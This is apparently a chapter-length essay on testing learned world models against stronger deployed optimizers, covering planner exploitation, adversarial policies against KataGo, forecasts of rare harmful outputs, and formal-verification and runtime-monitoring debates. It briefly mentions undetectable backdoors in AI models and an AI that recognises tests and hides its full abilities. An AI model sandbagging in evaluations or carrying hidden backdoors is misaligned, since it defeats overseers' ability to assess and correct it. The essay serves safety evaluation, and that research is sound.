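Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. People plant the errors they can imagine, and the search team is likely to imagine the same ones. Real errors have already survived the developers' own tests, which probably removed the easy ones. A planted error always makes the model differ from the reference, because only the model was altered, whereas a real error may be present in both. If the search would find only 30% of real errors, a clean result lowers the chance of an error in the example from 50% to just 41%.

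Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake, including those they never catch, from how many they catch twice. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that this method doesn't work for software flaws, partly because two searches for flaws aren't independent. Estimates based on planted faults have the same weakness if whatever makes a fault easy to plant also makes it easy to find.

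Testers can reduce the problem by reintroducing real errors that developers fixed in earlier versions, and by planting faults of different sizes. Suppose the team found all ten faults that affected a whole district but only six of the ten that affected a single stretch of road. The overall rate of 80% would mislead anyone worried about a slippery patch. The relevant rate is 60%, and with only ten faults its confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%.

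After this, the team has to search the original model again, because a large planted fault can draw an optimizer away from a small real one.

### What to report

A report of a clean search should let a reader work out what the search could have found. For the car, it might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Predicted and measured braking distances differ by at most 4.5 m |
| Inputs | 12 named roads, wet and dry, at 5 to 20 m/s, with new tyres and no ice |
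| Search budget | 400 stops chosen by the optimizer and 300 drawn at random from recorded trips |
| Optimizer | Bayesian optimization, in four runs of 100 stops from different starting points, with all settings |
| Reference | Measured stops on the real roads, accurate to 0.2 m |
| Result | No failures in either set; the random stops support a failure rate below about 1% on recorded trips |
| Planted faults | Found 10 of 10 that affected a district and 6 of 10 that affected a single stretch |

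The competition's rules are a good example to follow for the budget and optimizer. They fix the maximum number of simulations, require ten runs because most methods involve chance, and have an organiser check the submitted inputs. Small details matter in these checks. One tool's throttle settings were all just below the permitted limit of 61.2, but the file format rounded some of them up to exactly 61.2, and the checker rejected them.

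The team should also publish every input it tried, with its score, so that an outsider could see which regions the search barely tested and start a new search there. Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X so that it can analyse another tool's tests without running new ones.

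## Compare the tester's search with the deployed optimizer's

The team in the last example tested 700 stops, but the car's route planner may compare thousands of routes on every trip. The deployed optimizer is the planner, trained policy or AI system that will choose actions using the model, and it can search much harder than the testers did. If a search with effort A finds no discrepancy above ε, testers can run another with a much larger effort B and check whether it also finds none.

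The simplest case is a model with independent, normally distributed errors. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of a million is about 4.9. Suppose the errors in the car's predicted braking distances average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.2 m. A team that tries 1,000 inputs can expect its worst overshoot to be about 3.9 m, and it has a 92% chance of finding none above the 4.5 m threshold. A million inputs include about 88 overshoots above the threshold, and the worst is about 5.8 m. Trying a thousand times as many inputs increases the largest error by only half, but that is enough to refute the claim.

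Testers have one advantage over a planner because they can search directly for errors, while the planner searches for high scores. Suppose the real quality of plans varies as much as the model's errors do, and independently of them. The highest-scoring of a million plans would then score about 6.9 times the errors' standard deviation above average, and on average half of that excess would be error. Testers who measured every error directly would expect to find one that large in about 2,000 tries. The other half of the excess is real quality, so in this simple case a harder search still produces a better plan, though not as good as the model predicts.

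In real models, the largest error can grow more slowly than this as the search expands, or much faster. A model that always places a robot inside the right room can't misplace it by more than the room's length, however hard anyone searches. But if the chance of an error larger than a given size falls with the cube of that size, a thousandfold increase in effort makes the largest error ten times as large. The largest error also jumps as soon as the search reaches a rare kind of input, such as the slippery patch.

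An optimizer's tries aren't independent either, so it can find smaller errors than the same number of random tries would, or larger ones, as one did on the simulated optical processors. No formula gives the effect of extra effort in advance, so testers have to measure it.

### Executing the plan after every planning step

Tian and colleagues made this measurement on three latent world models. Their main planner uses the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences in each iteration and keeping the best 30. A planner normally executes only its final plan, but the researchers executed the current plan in the real simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting position.

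The navigation task described earlier, on which more planning made the plans worse, is called Wall. An agent has to go through a door between two rooms, and the success rates over 148 problems were:

| Planning iterations | Success |
|---|---|
| 11 (the best result) | 56% |
| 30 (the standard number) | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling over the standard 30 iterations, so anyone watching only that number would have thought the plans were still improving. The planner found a successful plan at some iteration for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. The researchers could directly compare the successful and failing plans on 61 problems, and the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan every time.

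They ran the same test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI, averages its sampled plans and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs. The table shows the share of solved problems that the final plan lost:

| World model | Task | Cross-entropy method | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 47% | – |
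| LeWorldModel | Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 16% | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | 8% | – |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze (navigating a maze) | 0% | – |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The same world model can therefore be fairly safe to plan with on one task and unsafe on another. The loss also depends on the planner. On Wall with JEPA-WM, testers who used the cross-entropy method would have measured less than half the loss of a deployed MPPI planner.

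The model's own scores couldn't identify the bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Measures of how unusual the predicted outcome looked did little better, scoring at most 0.63. This makes sense because the planner had optimized every plan to make its predicted outcome look like the goal, so failing plans also had realistic predicted endings. Looking for unusually large actions helped slightly on Wall but hardly at all on Cube, where the failing plans used ordinary actions in combinations that the model mispredicted.

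The researchers traced the large losses on Wall to a fault in the training data. The agent moved twice as far per action in the recorded images as in the stored positions. As a result, the model predicted only half the real movement, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model with corrected positions, the loss on Wall fell from 52% to 5%. The most dramatic result therefore comes from one mistake, and a model with clean data might do much better. But the validation loss, an ordinary accuracy check, had looked normal, and the planner found the fault within 30 iterations.

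They also built a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. A small neural network estimates from the predicted states how far the agent was told to move, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate. On Wall, this raised the success rate after 30 iterations from 39% to 76%. After 60 iterations the repaired planner succeeded only 65% of the time, so a team that tested the repair only at 30 would still have overestimated its success rate at 60.

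More planning effort did not always reduce success. Tripling the number of plans sampled per iteration changed success on Wall from 39% to 45%, which is too small a difference to rule out chance, whereas doubling the iterations lowered it to 28%. "Ten times the effort" can therefore mean different things, depending on whether it refers to samples or iterations. Replanning also made the problem harder to see. In the standard Wall procedure, the planner stops after ten iterations, the agent acts, and the planner starts again from where the agent ended up. The agent had solved 88% of problems by the second plan. Replanning may not help a car that has already overshot a junction, whereas the agent in Wall can try again after walking into a wall.

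### Whether other planners do the same

Liu, Fang and colleagues (*CriticJEPA*, 2026) found a milder version of this with a planner that improves its plans by following gradients. They saved 720 moments from a simulated robot's trips through a maze and executed the plan from each after different numbers of planning steps. The real distance from the target, measured in the model's encoded space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the gap between the real and predicted distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The last 80 steps mostly made the prediction less accurate, without making the plan much worse.

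The second measurement matters more to testers. The model was too optimistic by an average of 1.9 on recorded sequences of actions, but by 17.4 on the planner's own outputs. It also picked the best of eight recorded sequences 27% of the time, but did no better than chance with eight optimized plans. A team that checked this model only on recorded behaviour would have underestimated its error on the planner's outputs by a factor of about nine.

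In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied only the effort spent on a single decision in PushT. With 4, 8 and 12 updates to the plan, the agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. All the changes came from one of eight scenes, so this is only weak support.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), however, found no sign that a gradient-based planner exploits a learned model more than sampling-based planners do. Every planner overestimated its reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 with the shortest plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with plans three times as long. Part of this overestimation came from how the researchers trained the model to value outcomes, rather than from the search. The paper compared kinds of planner rather than amounts of search effort, but it shows that a more sophisticated optimizer isn't necessarily more dangerous.

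### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Testers may not have the strongest version of an agent, or may find that it fails too rarely to study. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used versions from earlier in training, which fail often and whose failures the training run has already recorded. They trained a neural network to predict, from a starting situation and the stage of training, whether the agent would fail. To test the finished agent, they sampled many starting situations, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

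The experiments used a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After a training run of only 300,000 episodes, the typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. The predictor found a fall after 33 episodes. For the car, it found a failure after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Reusing the old failures isn't enough, because an agent may have learned to handle those cases. For one of the humanoids, replaying every starting position that had caused a fall in training produced no falls, though random testing showed that the agent could still fall.

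This is encouraging for testers of world models, who could train a similar predictor on the errors that weaker planners exploit. However, Uesato and colleagues' agents failed less as they became stronger, so their early failures covered a wider range of cases than their later ones. A planner that exploits a model's errors can fail more as it becomes stronger, and some of the errors it reaches may be missing from the weaker planner's record.

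### Weak adversaries against superhuman Go programs

A tester doesn't have to outperform a system to find its faults. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. It won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though it lost to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

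The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Until just before the capture, KataGo usually predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which is also a search for moves that beat the current program. That search was about seven times as large as the adversary's but missed the fault. A smaller search can therefore succeed where a larger one failed, if it covers different cases. This also happened on a smaller scale with the car's speed limit, which a language model falsified in one simulation, while random search failed in 15,000.

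More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour. KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the resulting versions. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that same version, even with the version using more search.

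Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, and "positions" means how many KataGo or its replacement examined per move:

| Defence | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | A few per cent | 81% at 512 positions, 4% at 4,096 |
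| A vision transformer, a different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 positions | 78% at 65,536 |

The new attack on the first defence took 8% of the computation spent on the defence, and the new attack on the second took less than 5%. The 4% result is an improvement, because this attack stopped working once the defended program searched further. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had more training, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 positions.

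For a world model, the second column corresponds to the results of fixing an error and rerunning the search that found it, and the third to the results of a new search against the fixed model. Results from Go are good evidence that a weak searcher can find some of a strong system's faults, but nobody has shown that it can find them all.

### Forecasting what a larger search would find

If testers can't afford effort B, they can try to extrapolate from effort A. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for harmful outputs. A language model gives varied answers to the same question, so each question has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, even if no tester has seen one. The method works as follows:

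1. Measure p for a sample of questions and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of questions that score above ψ.
3. Extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, the forecast for the worst of n questions.

The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and misuse forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a normal curve to all the scores gave a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit.

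Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on a harder case, real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They show that the line tends to overestimate when large scores become rare quickly, as in a normal distribution, and to underestimate when large scores become rare slowly. It can underestimate badly when the small sample lacks a rare kind of input.

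The car's testers could apply the same method to discrepancies. Suppose that in 300 random stops, one in ten has an error above 1 m and one in a hundred has an error above 2 m. Extending the line gives an error of 3 m for the worst stop in a thousand. If the sample missed the slippery patch, the real figure is 15.3 m, and the testers could not infer this from the 300 measurements.

Repeating the same input is another kind of effort if the system's output is partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by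 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts assume that later inputs come from the same source as the early ones. Jones and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover people who adapt their questions to the model. A planner adapts its actions to the model at every decision, so the forecasts are better suited to estimating what more random testing would find than what a stronger optimizer would find.

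### Plot discrepancy against effort

The most direct approach is to run the deployed optimizer with the same objective and settings, and compare its plans with the reference at several levels of effort. If the planner will use 30 iterations, testers could execute its plans after 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. They should plot the average and largest discrepancy at each level, along with how well the plans worked when executed. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems. Executing plans after every one of 30 iterations would then take 1,500 runs, which is easy in a simulator. On a test track, the five levels would take 250 runs, and even that may be too many unless most of them can be done in a more detailed simulator instead.

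Testers should separately increase the number of iterations, the number of candidates and the length of the plan. They should also run a second search that maximises the discrepancy directly, and plot a separate curve for it. The planner reveals only the errors that its current objective leads it to, and a new destination or cost function could lead it to others. In the PushT experiments, BasinLens found large errors far more often with 64 inputs than with 16, so a team that stopped at 16 would have had no reason to think it had found the worst errors.

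If the discrepancy first exceeds ε at 100 iterations, designers can limit the planner to 30 and claim roughly a threefold margin, but only in the number of iterations. The software has to enforce this limit, because some planners search until a fixed time runs out and will run more iterations on a faster computer without anyone changing a setting.

A curve that stays flat well beyond the deployed budget is much better evidence than a single search that finds no failures at a small budget. It applies only to the optimizer that produced it, and a narrow fault can still make the curve jump at larger budgets. Any change to the planner or the model, including a repair such as the retraining in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, requires a new curve. The old failures are worth keeping as a quick check that a repair worked, but the new curve has to come from a fresh search against the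 repaired model.

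## Judge reliance on the model when the deployed AI is more capable than its testers

Testers can run a route planner for ten times its normal number of iterations to see whether the errors grow. They can't do this if the deployed optimizer is an AI system that already searches better than any tool they have, knows more physics than they do, and can think of actions they haven't considered. Researchers disagree about whether testing could ever justify relying on a world model in that case. Much depends on what the system's operators let it do.

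### What the testers have in their favour

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about the model, and a weak searcher can sometimes find one, as the adversary did against KataGo. But the deployed AI also needs only one error to cause harm. If a model has ten serious errors and the testers have an independent 90% chance of finding each, they have only a 35% chance of finding them all. Testers can therefore reject a bad model much more easily than they can confirm that a model is good.

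Testers can also look inside the model, for example by following its gradients or reading its code. This helps, but they may still miss a fault. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that an AI model could contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Another advantage is that testers can repeat a run as often as they like, while the deployed AI may get only one attempt. The AI can rehearse in its own model, but then its plan depends on that model's accuracy.

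The testers' best option is to restrict the system to what they have tested. Suppose a route planner can choose only from 200 routes, and testers have measured the braking distance on every stretch at the permitted speeds. In the same conditions, even a much better optimizer can't find a longer braking distance than the longest they measured. But the planner also can't use a better route that nobody has tested, and finding better plans is usually the reason for using a capable AI.

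### A model with no input for road surface

Restricting the system's choices works only if testers know which conditions matter. Suppose the braking model's only input is the speed v, but the real braking distance also depends on the road surface s:

M(v) = v² / (2 × 0.8 × g)

R(v, s) = v² / (2 × μ(s) × g)

The model predicts a stopping distance of 25.5 m from 20 m/s on every road, so even an unlimited search of the model can't find the 40.8 m stop on the slippery patch.

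Retraining wouldn't fix the model either. A model whose only input is speed must predict the same braking distance on a dry road and on the patch, so from 20 m/s its prediction for one of them will be off by at least 7.65 m, half the difference between the two braking distances. That exceeds the 4.5 m margin whatever friction coefficient the model uses.

This gives testers a way to detect a missing variable before they know what it is. They repeat a stop with all the model's inputs unchanged. If the results differ by more than the measurement error, something outside the model is affecting them. But the missing variable has to change between the repeats, and ordinary test procedures often keep it constant:

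| Missing variable | Why it may stay constant in tests | Experiment that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | The team uses one dry track | Repeat the same stop on many roads |
| Brake temperature | The team lets the brakes cool between stops | Make ten stops in quick succession |
| Tyre wear | The test cars are new | Test cars that customers have driven for years |
| Other drivers' habits | Few self-driving cars are on the road | A gradual launch, with close monitoring |

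A deployed system acts over longer periods than its tests cover, so it can cause failures that build up over many actions, such as overheated brakes. A 1,500 kg car moving at 20 m/s has 300 kJ of kinetic energy. If all of this goes into 30 kg of iron brake discs, one stop heats them by about 22°C, which makes little difference. Ten stops with no cooling would heat them by more than 200°C, and very hot brakes can lose much of their force. A planner that saves time by braking late at every junction could cause this loss even if testers had checked each stop separately.

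The last row is harder to test because the system changes the world the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles may stop being good evidence that a self-driving car is safe if people start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars. They argue that developers should assume powerful AI will create new situations. Testers can't fully reproduce those situations before launch.

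A capable system might also exploit a physical effect that its testers didn't think to model. Attackers have already done this in computer security, breaking into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues mention. In one such technique, Rowhammer, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A model in which memory cells don't affect one another can't predict this, so no search within it would find the attack. An experiment on a real chip would reveal it, but only if someone tried that unusual access pattern and checked the neighbouring rows.

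Sometimes the experiment that would expose an error in a world model is too dangerous to run. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) discusses a proposal to prove that DNA sequences are safe to manufacture, and argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Testers can't infect people to check the prediction, so they would have to rely on stand-ins such as cell cultures, which may not reproduce whatever makes the virus dangerous.

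### Cautious models instead of exact ones

Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

For the car, such a model might specify only that friction is always between 0.4 and 0.9. From 20 m/s, it predicts a braking distance between 22.7 and 51.0 m. This range includes the 40.8 m stop on the patch, so the prediction is correct even though the model has no input for road surface. To guarantee a stop within 30 m, designers would have to limit the speed to 15.3 m/s. The car would be slower on dry roads, but finding a slippery road would let a planner break the 30-metre rule only if the road's friction was below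 0.4.

This also makes the testers' work easier, because they only have to look for the most slippery road the car could reach. If they find ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, they have refuted the model. Allowing for that ice would cut the speed limit to 7.7 m/s.

Dickson also objects that a useful model would need extremely detailed data about the starting state of the world. Ammann replies that this is true only if the model has to make exact predictions. The friction range supports Ammann's point, since designers don't need to measure every road if they have good reason to believe the lower limit.

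Critics doubt that anyone can find useful ranges for more complicated systems. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology required for some of these proofs is far beyond current science. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound over-approximations are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone would produce such an over-approximation for human psychology.

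In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a critic argued that a world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw, or else forbid all code. The critic thought that telling them apart would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. A defender replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs that the AI might produce. For example, people can prove a cryptographic protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling everyone who uses it. The critic answered that the safety variables may depend on almost anything in the world.

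The defender is right about some specifications and the critic about others. A friction range works because one number captures most of the road surface's effect on braking, and engineers can measure its usual limits. Nobody has a similar number for what a persuasive message might lead people to do. A cautious model of human behaviour would have to allow for so many reactions that a verifier would reject almost every message.

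Dalrymple and colleagues give two more replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can then attack the assumptions, though an explicit assumption can still be false. The second is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the AI might have such a model without its testers being able to extract, understand or check it.

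They also suggest including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most p at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 10,000, this is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 3% for 36,000 steps, which is one hour at ten steps a second. The limit p must also hold for the steps the deployed system will choose, not just for ordinary driving.

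### Where the debate stands in 2026

Dickson expects formal verification to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. For example, engineers used formal verification to check the design of software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

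A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dickson treats Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal as if it made the same strong claims as an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. The commenter points to narrower goals in the proposal, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. This goal is much more practical because the machine could check sequences against a list without simulating a human body. But Dickson's objection still applies to another goal in the proposal, which is to verify that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a set limit.

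The Safeguarded AI programme has always planned to start with fairly predictable systems. In the programme's original thesis (2024), Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood in principle and that weren't too sensitive to starting conditions, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple also argued that a test that finds no problems gives very little confidence about untested situations, and that teams of people must audit a world model before anyone treats it as true.

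The programme still funds research on cautious models. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on languages that could "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. But much of the programme's recent investment is in software, where the world model is usually simpler because the code largely determines what the program does. ARIA's programme page lists eight new projects, funded with £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

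Dickson also considers verified software worthwhile, so the two sides now agree on at least one use of formal verification. The programme has not necessarily accepted Dickson's argument about physical systems, however. ARIA says the programme moved towards software because it needed to have an effect sooner and because feedback is faster in information technology. Ammann's 2026 thesis still includes physical control systems among the programme's later goals.

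Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This is more realistic, but it supports a safety claim less strongly. For example, one of the cart predictions conserved momentum and energy perfectly but still described the wrong collision.

### Using the deployed AI to attack the model

If the deployed AI is the best searcher available, testers can ask it to attack the world model before they let it act. They could give it the same tools and computing time it will have once deployed, and reward it for each discrepancy above ε that they confirm against the reference.

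Such an AI might read accident reports and research on tyres, notice that the braking model leaves out road surface, and propose a test on a polished or oily road. A numerical optimizer can't do this, because it can vary only the quantities its users give it.

Testers can check an error that the AI reports in the world model without trusting the AI. For example, if it reports that the model gets the braking distance wrong on a particular road, they can drive there and measure it. They have no comparable way to confirm a report that there are no errors, and an AI that can recognise tests may not show its full abilities in them. The errors it finds are therefore much better evidence about the world model than its failure to find any.

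Using several AI systems from different developers would make the search for errors more reliable, especially if testers reward each system for finding errors that the others missed. The systems could still miss the same errors, because many AI systems learn from similar data. Testers can plant faults to help identify a system that searches poorly. Ammann's 2026 thesis assumes that AI can greatly speed up verification without people having to trust it blindly, but notes that the size of the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

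### Conditions that make a weaker claim defensible

Testers can't defend the claim that a model will be accurate wherever a more capable optimizer takes it. They may be able to defend a narrower one, such as:

*For the next 30 days, this version of the planner will keep every stop within 30 m on these 12 roads, at up to 15 m/s, as long as friction stays above 0.4.*

The list of roads and the speed limit reduce the number of situations testers have to cover. Software outside the planner should enforce both, so that a better planner can't bypass them. Someone also has to justify the friction limit, perhaps with measurements from every road in bad weather and a rule that the car stays parked when there is ice.

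Runtime checks can reduce how far ahead the model has to be right. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The system checks only that the backup could still bring it to safety after the next two steps, rather than verifying the capable controller's whole plan.

Suppose the car checks this every 0.1 seconds and assumes the lowest permitted friction coefficient, 0.4. It is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 33 m away, and the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². After two steps, the car would have travelled 3.0 m and would need another 30.2 m to stop, for a total of 33.2 m. The check therefore rejects the plan and the backup brakes. Braking now takes 28.7 m, so the car stops in time. The check works however capable the planner is, and the model has to be accurate for only a few seconds.

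However, the backup must not depend on the same false assumption as the plan. If the friction coefficient is really 0.3, the car needs 38 m to stop and hits the obstacle. The design also needs a safe state to return to, such as a stopped car. No such state exists after a virus is released, because nobody can recall it.

A monitor may detect a slippery road only once the car is braking hard on it, because gentle braking uses only a small part of the available grip. The car could detect it earlier by braking hard for a moment when the road is empty, or by using measurements from cars ahead. Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. That would be true of a guarantee about the real world, but monitoring would still be useful if developers only had a proof about a model.

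The 30-day limit exists because the optimizer and the world will both change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This is safer than waiting for someone to notice that the old tests no longer apply. An upgrade to the planner requires new tests straight away, and a new tool may also require new inputs. For example, if an update lets the planner adjust the tyre pressure, the set of valid inputs has to include tyre pressure, and testers need new measurements of its effects.

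Some uses can't meet these conditions. If an AI designs new DNA sequences, a mistake could be irreversible, and testers may have no safe way to check the world model's prediction. A laboratory could still let the AI choose from sequences that people have already studied and approved, but it shouldn't manufacture a new sequence just because the world model predicts that it is harmless.
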